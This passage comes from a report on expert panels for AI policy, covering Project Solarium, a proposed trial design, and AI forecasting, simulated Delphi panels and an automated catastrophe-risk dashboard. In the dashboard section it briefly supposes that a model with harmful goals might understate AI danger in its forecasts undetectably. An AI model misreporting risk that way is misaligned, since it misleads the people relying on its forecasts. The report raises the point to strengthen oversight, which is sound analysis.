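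None of these experiments compared teams of mixed professions with teams from a single profession, because the researchers assigned forecasters to the ordinary teams at random. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) did find in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that political knowledge, cognitive ability and open-mindedness predicted accuracy, so an organiser choosing between two economists could reasonably prefer the more open-minded one.

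### What would make a proposal useful

A proposal is useful if decision-makers do better with it than they would have without it. Nobody can observe that directly, but there are several partial checks.

| Criterion | How to check it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Two people search for each main provision in documents older than the workshop | Bad ideas can be new |
| Blind expert rating | Specialists score proposals without knowing who wrote them | Raters may share the writers' assumptions |
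| Survival under criticism | New critics get a fixed time to find a way round the proposal | A vague proposal gives critics nothing to attack |
| Adoption | A law or company policy contains the provision, and an earlier draft did not | Officials may have had the idea already, or it may be a bad one |
| Effect | Compare places that adopted the proposal with similar places that didn't | Takes years, and a worldwide treaty leaves nowhere to compare |

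Blind rating is the quickest check, but raters need preparation. In *LitPivot* (2026), a study of a tool for developing research ideas, two specialists rated ideas without knowing whether the writers had used the tool. Their agreement was 0.389 at first, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.804 after three rounds of discussing the guidelines, which took about 140 minutes. Their agreement covered one narrow standard, whether an idea was well grounded in earlier work. They didn't rate feasibility or impact, on the view that no one can judge those until someone carries out the idea. Raters of a treaty would probably need longer, and they could end up agreeing on a standard that has little to do with whether the treaty would work.

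On the rating form in *IdeaTaste* (2026), raters score each idea separately for soundness, contribution and feasibility, and pick one of five probability bands for its success. They also guess whether they are reading a real paper or an AI-generated one, which shows whether the blinding worked. Raters in a study of panels could likewise guess what sort of team wrote each proposal.

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) describes a more demanding test, in which researchers randomly assigned research ideas to people to carry out, so that nobody could pick only the promising ones. Blind reviewers then judged the finished projects. One idea was so vague that the person assigned to it had to invent the method. A sponsor could test policy proposals in a similar way by giving each one to a legal drafter who had no part in writing it. If the drafter can't turn "strong international oversight" into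 clauses, the sponsor learns of the problem before the proposal reaches a parliament.

No published experiment appears to have compared mixed and single-discipline teams of people on AI strategy by any of these criteria. The closest is *Beyond Brainstorming* (2025), which tested AI agents working on research ideas. Teams of agents with different specialisms beat a single agent, but teams that mixed junior and senior roles did about as well as teams that mixed specialisms, so the benefit didn't depend on mixing disciplines. An agent told to act as an economist also lacks an economist's career and professional contacts, so the study is a weak guide to human panels.

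### What became of the workshops' output

Without experiments, the next best evidence would be a record of governments or companies acting on workshop proposals. Organisers often claim such influence, but their claims need careful reading because a workshop can get credit for an organisation's successes that it had nothing to do with.

The summary of Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* mentions Threshold 2030, the conference on AI's economic effects, alongside claims that the organisation's research informed a proposed US reporting rule and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Further down, the review credits the influence on both to a separate report on national registries of AI models. The conference cost $77,000 and had 25 expert participants by the review's count (about $3,100 each). Convergence Analysis claims it led to new research priorities,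 new collaborations and a 200-page report.

The conference exposed a lack of concrete economic policies for advanced AI, which led Convergence Analysis to start a project to commission some, with a collection of essays and a fellowship for junior researchers. The conference therefore had some influence, though on its own organisers. The organisers of the Singapore meeting on research priorities also held a second one in 2026, which suggests they found the first worthwhile but doesn't show that any funder moved money as a result.

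Outside adoption is rarer and usually smaller. Anyone can verify that Metaculus published four of the questions that came out of the conditional-tree interviews. The claim about the European code could also be checked by comparing drafts from before and after the recommendations and asking the drafters where the wording came from. Convergence Analysis' most believable claim is that it helped with a proposal for a registry of AI chips, which reached the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April 2024 and was then shelved. The claim is believable because the details are specific and there is little reason to boast about a shelved proposal.

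There seems to be no public evidence that these workshops changed what any government did. They are recent, and legislation is slow. But a sponsor who is told that such workshops shape policy should ask to see a policy document that one of them influenced.

### Project Solarium

A much older exercise did leave such a document. In May 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wanted an alternative to ever-rising defence spending. Meeting in the White House solarium, he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, settled on three rival strategies towards the Soviet Union. *Project Solarium* (Smith, Clayton and Bray, 2025) describes how three seven-member task forces each developed one strategy and argued for it, much as lawyers argue a case.

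Task Force A, led by the diplomat George Kennan, defended containment, the policy he had devised to limit Soviet expansion without seeking a war. Task Force B argued for drawing a line and threatening general war if Soviet forces crossed it. Task Force C argued for pushing Soviet power back, including by covert action. A separate panel wrote the terms of reference. All three teams received the same background papers and had to work out costs, casualties, timetables and the reactions of allies and Congress.

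The plan attached to Eisenhower's *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State* (1953) called for people suited to the case they would argue, with Soviet specialists and a nuclear weapons expert on team B and people with covert operations experience on team C. It scheduled a first presentation, criticism from the panel, a revision and a semi-final presentation before the final one to the president. The teams worked for about six weeks at the National War College, under the cover story that they were reviewing military education. They were less mixed than the planners had intended. Several outsiders dropped out, and 12 of the 21 members who presented held military rank.

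Smith and colleagues write that the three teams worked in isolation until their first run-through, but the plan called for frequent joint sessions to exchange ideas. The discrepancy matters to anyone copying the method, because teams that compare notes every week can't be treated as independent sources.

On 16 July the teams presented their cases. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1953), Eisenhower said he had never attended a better staff presentation, and thought the similarities mattered more than the differences. He asked the teams to combine the best features of their cases into one policy. After six weeks together they knew where they disagreed, and they refused, saying their differences could be "compromised into a watered-down position but not really agreed to". Eisenhower "seemed very put out".

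Lay's (1953) *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary* summarised the dispute for the council. Task Force C believed the Soviet Union would never fall apart by itself and had to be "shaken apart". Task Force A thought the Soviet Union might change if the West waited, and asked what anyone would put in its place after winning a war. Consensus documents leave out disagreements like this, and recording them is probably the best reason to imitate the procedure.

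Officials then merged the proposals. On 29 October, the National Security Council (1953) adopted NSC 162/2, a policy that kept containment and relied heavily on nuclear weapons. Smith and colleagues say the policy was issued without reference to Solarium, but its list of references includes a memorandum titled "Project Solarium". This shows that the exercise fed into the policy, though it is harder to say how much the exercise changed it.

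*Solarium at 70* (Hudson, 2023) traces how the Solarium exercise became famous. Most of its papers stayed secret until the mid-1980s, when historians were reassessing Eisenhower, and the Cold War ended well for the United States soon afterwards. Some of the historians Hudson discusses think Eisenhower mostly knew what he wanted and used the teams to win over his own officials. Melvyn Leffler notes that the options did not include easing tensions with Moscow. Ionut Popescu objects that defence costs kept rising, which Eisenhower had hoped to prevent. Task Force A had estimated that its programme would cost more than the planned budget. According to the National Park Service, the US nuclear arsenal grew from about 1,000 weapons in 1953 to more than 18,000 by 1961.

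Smith and colleagues nevertheless call Solarium a "proven" method. One case can't prove it, even if we count the whole Cold War as a success. Suppose the United States had an 80 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war if the exercise improved its strategy, and a 75 percent chance if it made no difference. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now put the chance that it helped at

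0.80 / (0.80 + 0.75) = 52 percent

Seventy years of peace between the superpowers would have moved them by two percentage points. More cases would help, but Hudson knows of no president, Eisenhower included, who has repeated the exercise. The closest imitation is a commission on cybersecurity that Congress set up in 2019. Like Eisenhower's exercise, it used three teams and had no comparison group. It produced more than 75 recommendations.

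Still, a government could cheaply try the format on AI. Convergence Analysis has already named three rival strategies: an international moratorium, control by a single powerful overseer, and speeding up defensive technology. The government could assign each strategy to a team that believes in it, give all the teams the same facts, and require costs and timetables from each. This would at least produce three plans detailed enough to compare. A fourth team should be free to propose something else, given what Leffler noticed about 1953.

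### The missing experiment

A proper trial of mixed teams is feasible, though it would be large. Researchers could recruit people in blocks of 48, with 12 each of machine-learning researchers, economists, former officials and forecasters. They would randomly assign four people from each profession to mixed teams, four to a team of their own and four to work alone. Each block would then have four mixed teams, four single-discipline teams and 16 people working alone. Every profession would be equally common in all three conditions, so differences in skill between professions wouldn't bias the comparison.

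Everyone would get the same briefing and six hours to answer the same question, such as how two governments could detect a banned training run. Team members would write alone before talking. To make the hours equal, the people working alone would be sorted afterwards into groups of four, one from each profession. They would rank one another's proposals privately, without discussing them, and the top-ranked proposal would represent the group. Editors would put all the proposals into one format and remove obvious signs of the writers' backgrounds. Outside specialists would then rate each proposal from 1 to 10 and guess which condition it came from.

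The main comparison would be between mixed and single-discipline teams. The number of teams needed in each condition is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and σ is the standard deviation of the proposals' scores. The figure 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ. The spread in scores comes partly from the proposals and partly from the raters, and using more raters reduces the second part:

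σ² = (spread of true quality)² + (spread of one rater's errors)² / number of raters

We assume that true quality has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, that each rater's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and that a difference of 0.75 points is worth finding.

| Raters per proposal | σ | Teams per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 112 |
| 4 | 1.44 | 58 |
| 8 | 1.33 | 50 |

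Having four raters score each proposal would nearly halve the number of teams needed, while adding another four raters would reduce it by only eight more teams. With four raters, 15 blocks would give 60 teams per condition, or 720 participants in all. At $100 an hour, the participants' time would cost $432,000. Having four raters spend 20 minutes each on all 360 proposals would add $48,000.

Recruiting participants would be harder than paying them. Only 3 percent of the experts invited to the recent survey on AI and the economy completed it. At that rate, recruiting the 540 people who aren't forecasters would take 18,000 invitations. A better design would have 240 people work in all three conditions, in random order, with a different question each time. The total hours would stay the same and the number of invitations would fall to 6,000, although fewer people may agree to 18 hours of work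 than to six. The analysis would also have to account for the same person appearing in several teams.

Even this trial could miss a modest benefit. The smallest difference it can reliably detect corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25 between mixing and quality. Wallrich and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.042 for job-related diversity in ordinary teams, and detecting an effect that small would take more than 2,000 teams per condition. A larger effect is plausible here because mixing four professions creates a much greater contrast than exists between most office teams. But if the trial detected no difference, the right conclusion would be that mixing disciplines doesn't help much, and sponsors could then choose panels based on cost and the facts they need.

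The researchers should also ask participants for forecasts, before and after the group work, on about twenty questions that resolve within a year. This would take each person perhaps an extra hour and would test whether mixing professions makes forecasts more accurate. The Good Judgment Project could not test this because it filled its teams at random.

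## Using AI models as panellists and facilitators

Recruiting experts is often the hardest part of running a panel, whereas a sponsor can run dozens of AI models in an afternoon for a small fraction of what a human panel costs. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people on ordinary short-term questions. There is much less evidence about how well they forecast on the long-run and conditional questions that sponsors usually want a panel on advanced AI to answer.

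### How well AI systems forecast

ForecastBench, a public benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from regularly updated figures such as share prices, and market questions come from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and a system from Cassi AI (p = 0.41) or systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14 to 0.16). The remaining gaps could be due to chance, but this does not establish equal skill. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

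Cassi's system is a sort of panel. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters out what is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final number.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to object, but two of its points are good. First, the human forecasts date from July 2024, and the people who made them worked mostly alone and rarely updated them. ForecastBench therefore compares AI with skilled individuals, and teams did better than individuals in the Good Judgment Project's experiments. Second, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, and it isn't clear how far the top systems of 2026 also copy the market. A system that mostly copies market prices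 will look as skilled as the market, but it will have no price to copy for questions such as whether a treaty on training runs would prevent a disaster.

Metaculus runs a contest between bots and people who are still forecasting. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. The new p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the bots have clearly improved, but it is unclear which side is now ahead. Professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so an organiser who wants AI panellists should pick a few good ones.

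In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, published in August, de Neufville (2026) dropped an earlier view, published the year before, that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. At the time, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but anyone can check the leaderboard.

Nearly all of this evidence is about the near future. Metaculus scored 297 questions in its spring 2026 contest, all due to resolve between January and May. The good record also seems not to extend to AI progress. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI then solved one. Adding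 AI panellists to a human panel therefore probably won't correct the panel's tendency to underestimate AI progress.

### A Delphi study without people

In a simulated Delphi, language models play all the experts. Lorenz and Fritz built one of the most complete versions. The organiser first writes an evidence pack, which defines the quantity to be estimated, states the assumptions and supplies the data. Software sends this pack to a model five times, each time with a different persona. For questions about cyberattacks, the personas were a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each run produces an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons.

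Another run of the model acts as mediator and summarises the estimates, the main arguments for higher and lower numbers, and the points of agreement, without attributing anything to a particular persona. The software adds this summary to each persona's next prompt, collects the revised estimates and combines them, usually by taking the mean, or the median for skewed quantities.

Nobody can observe the true chance that an attack succeeds, so Lorenz and Fritz tested their panels on something similar they could check, AI systems' published scores on three hacking benchmarks. They hid one system's score at a time and had a panel estimate it from the others.

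| Benchmark | Panels' average error | Error from guessing the average of the other scores | Correlation with true scores, names hidden | Correlation, names shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7–6.1 points | 12.3 points | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Cybench | 4.5–4.9 points | 20.0 points | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| CyberGym | 4.9–5.6 points | 16.7 points | −0.40 | 0.92 |

The errors are for panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. When the names of the benchmark and the AI systems were hidden, the panels could do little more than guess near the average of the scores they had. That can easily produce a negative correlation, because removing a high score lowers the average of the rest. Most of the improvement came from revealing which AI systems had taken the test, probably because the training data covered those systems or their predecessors.

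These are good results, but predicting a benchmark score from twenty similar scores is much easier than predicting how many criminals will take up ransomware. The largest errors on CyberGym came when the hidden system was better than all the others, and forecasting next year's AI always means predicting systems better than any yet measured. The panels' plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. The test used a single round, so it supports averaging five answers but is no evidence that the mediator's summary or the revision improves accuracy.

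### Agreement with human experts

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human studies. In one, two panels of cybersecurity experts had estimated the chance that an attacker with AI help could develop working malware, and their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel's estimates were 5.0 points from those of the more worried panel, which is closer than the human panels were to each other, but at least 11.6 points from those of the less worried panel. The Opus panel's estimates were 12.8 points from the more worried panel's and generally higher, so they were even further from the less worried panel's.

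The second study was SaferAI's ransomware case, with its nine human experts. The simulated panels came close to the human medians on probabilities but not on open-ended numbers, such as how many gangs there would be. Murray and colleagues had found the same pattern with five simulated expert personas running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The personas' estimates of quantities were often lower than the human experts', with narrower ranges, especially for very capable AI. In Lorenz and Fritz's study, however, another Claude model, Opus 4.1, gave larger increases than the human experts for the most capable AI. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the model, and perhaps on the prompt, so an organiser can't apply a standard correction.

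Murray and colleagues used only one round, because a second round hardly changed the quality of the estimates in early trials. One cybersecurity expert reviewed all the simulated estimates for implausible values. This review should catch absurd numbers, but estimates that are consistently a third too low will look plausible.

The third study was about ice sheets and sea level. For 2050, with strong warming, both AI panels' medians were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, the two AI panels differed by a factor of 2.6. Lorenz and Fritz then reran the GPT-5.1 panel with observations published after the human study, which lowered its medians by 11 to 28 percent. Nobody knows whether the new figures are better, but few sponsors could afford to reconvene the human experts to ask how they would revise theirs.

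The evidence on AI ratings of future scenarios is less encouraging. Lorenz and Fritz cite a 2024 study by Mueller and colleagues in which these ratings correlated only moderately with human ratings and tended to be more positive.

A hybrid Delphi uses an AI model alongside human experts. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, first had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answer the questions behind six published expert consensus documents, on subjects such as concussion and high blood pressure. Gemini could use only sources from before each study, and it matched 95 percent of the conclusions. However, it may still have learned the published answers in training. In a second test, six clinicians rated 20 statements about insomnia, and Gemini's answers matched the direction of their ratings 95 percent of the time. Those statements came from one of the same six documents, so this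 result has a similar weakness.

Speed and Metwally then ran panels of six senior coaches and academics on endurance running (143 statements) and strength training (159). Gemini diverged from the panel on four of the strength statements, all of which needed judgement about particular circumstances. The last expert in each panel added no new themes, which suggests that six people may be enough when a model summarises the literature. But the members of each panel shared a field, and a panel with an economist, a chip engineer and a diplomat would probably take longer to run out of new reasons. AI policy also has much less settled literature than exercise or insomnia, so a model has less reliable material to summarise. Speed and Metwally did this work at Google, which makes Gemini, so researchers elsewhere should repeat it.

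### Five personas are not five experts

Giving one model five personas adds very little independent judgement. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Reporting that five simulated experts agreed to within half a point would be accurate but misleading. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, not by the final spread.

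In the malware study, they also replaced the five specialist personas with five identical superforecaster personas. The estimates changed by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1, so the malware analyst persona evidently contributed little of what a real malware analyst would.

The earlier formula for the benefit of adding panellists also applies to personas. Under it, five people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.3 independent forecasters. If the errors of personas on one model have a correlation of 0.9 (an illustration, since nobody has measured it for questions like these), five personas are equivalent to 1.09 independent forecasters, and a thousand are equivalent to 1.11. An organiser gets more from running one persona on each of five models from different developers than from running five on one model.

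Models from different developers can make the same mistake. According to the ransomware briefing, 30 percent of victims pay, and those who pay lose $550,000. The question was about the second figure, but four of the five personas on each model started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 percent of the human median at every level of AI capability.

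### The automated risk dashboard

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard in September on which four leading models forecast catastrophes, meaning events that kill at least 10 percent of the world's population. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the dashboard runs weekly. Each model searches the web itself and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The headline figure is the median of the four models' probabilities. The institute had put a similar question to LEAP's experts in May and June.

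| Catastrophe caused by AI | Median of four AI models | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The four models' forecasts for 2050 had a median of 6 percent and ranged from 1.5 percent (Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra). Since the middle two forecasts average 6 percent and neither is above 7.5 percent, both must be at least 4.5 percent. Three of the forecasts were therefore broadly similar, and Opus 5's was much lower.

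This matters because the line-up changes when stronger models come out. If a new model replaced GPT-6 Astra and gave 1.5 percent, as Opus 5 did, the headline figure would drop from 6 percent to between 3 and 3.75 percent, even though the risk had not changed. The institute could avoid this by running old and new models side by side for a few weeks and publishing both series.

The dashboard allows only one model per family, but at launch all four models came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies sell AI, and both decide how to train their models to discuss its dangers. This training can affect the forecasts even if nobody has tampered with them. A model that had acquired harmful goals might also have a reason to understate the danger, and nobody could detect this from its forecast alone. Human panels that include AI company staff have a similar problem, and the same partial remedy applies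 here. The organisers can add models from other developers and show whether the combined figure changes.

A more ordinary worry is that the models repeat opinions they have read. Their training data contain decades of argument and fiction about AI disasters, and a web search can turn up the latest expert survey. The dashboard's figure for 2050 is three times the LEAP experts', so the models aren't just copying that survey, but they may be repeating something else. An organiser can check by giving a model one briefing full of reassuring test results and another full of alarming ones. If its probability barely changes, it is probably repeating an opinion. Blocking pages that contain other people's forecasts would be another useful test.

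The dashboard also has conditional forecasts. Each model predicts the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI capability, in six months, and then forecasts risk for higher and lower scores. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise a risk of 0.47 percent to about 0.67 percent.

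It is hard to know how far to trust these answers. Alexander, writing in November 2026, reports that about a year earlier the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. Answers to questions about cause and effect are even harder to check.

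The institute's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and observe the effect directly. Bad forecasts of the game would be a strong reason not to rely on a system, though good ones wouldn't prove that it can forecast the effects of a treaty.

### AI as a facilitator

The ransom misunderstanding suggests a low-risk use for AI models: testing the questionnaire before any expert sees it. An organiser can run the draft on several models and check their reasons for signs that they interpret a term differently, which would take about an hour. This might have caught the confusion between probabilities and vote shares in LEAP's question about AI progress. People can still misread a question that every model interprets correctly, so this test doesn't replace a trial with two or three specialists.

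Models can also mediate between people. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. Participants wrote their opinions on a political question. One model drafted possible group statements, a second predicted how each participant would rank them, and the system chose the draft with the best predicted support across the group. Participants then criticised the draft, and the system revised it. In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred these statements to ones by human mediators and often moved towards a shared position afterwards.

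A statement that everyone likes isn't necessarily right, and these participants were members of the public discussing political issues, not specialists estimating a risk. Expert panels already tend to produce agreeable documents that leave out their main disagreements. For a panel on a training ban, it would be more useful to have a model draft the best case for each side and let each side correct its own. The model could also read the panellists' written reasons and propose cruxes, such as whether inspectors could find a hidden data centre. The panellists would still have to estimate how much each answer would change their minds.

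Summaries need checking because a panellist may never see an argument that the summary leaves out. SaferAI tested its reviewer by planting false numbers, and an organiser could similarly test an AI mediator by adding one unusual but relevant argument to the reasons being summarised and checking whether it appears in the summary. If points made by only one person tend to disappear, the organiser should circulate the original reasons as well.

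Speed and Metwally kept a human facilitator, who chose the model's sources, wrote its prompts and classified the experts' reasons. The facilitator could also count experts with quite different ratings as agreeing if their reasons pointed to the same conditions. This could be valuable for AI policy, where an engineer who rates a pause 5 and a former official who rates it 2 may both think it would work only with inspections. But this discretion gives the facilitator a lot of power over whether the panel appears to agree, so the panel's report should also include the original ratings.

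### What to leave to people

AI panels save so much time and money that organisers will probably use them whatever their faults. Repeating the process with SaferAI's nine human experts for its other eight risk models would have taken up to 72 person-months of part-time work. Alexander notes that hiring superforecasters for a single problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AI panels are especially attractive when a risk model needs hundreds of rough inputs. Analysts can vary each input, find the few that change the result, and have the human experts focus on those.

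On a mixed panel, people should submit their first estimates before seeing any model output, so that they don't anchor on a model's number. The organiser can circulate the AI panel's reasons before the second round, and should publish the AI panel's forecasts separately. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does something like this for political events. It shows forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies' systems, with the AI systems' reasons, so readers can see where the forecasts differ.

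People are hardest to replace with a model when they know something unpublished. A hospital's security manager may know that the backups failed their last test, and a former inspector may know which excuses a government uses to delay a visit. A model can use such facts only if someone puts them in the evidence pack. Interviewing these people first may improve a simulated panel more than adding personas would.

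People should also choose the question and make the final decision, partly because both involve values. A model can list who might pay for an AI accident, but it has no authority to decide who should. A model playing a Chinese official can suggest objections to a treaty, which may help drafters early on. Before relying on those objections, drafters should show the draft to someone who has worked in the Chinese government.
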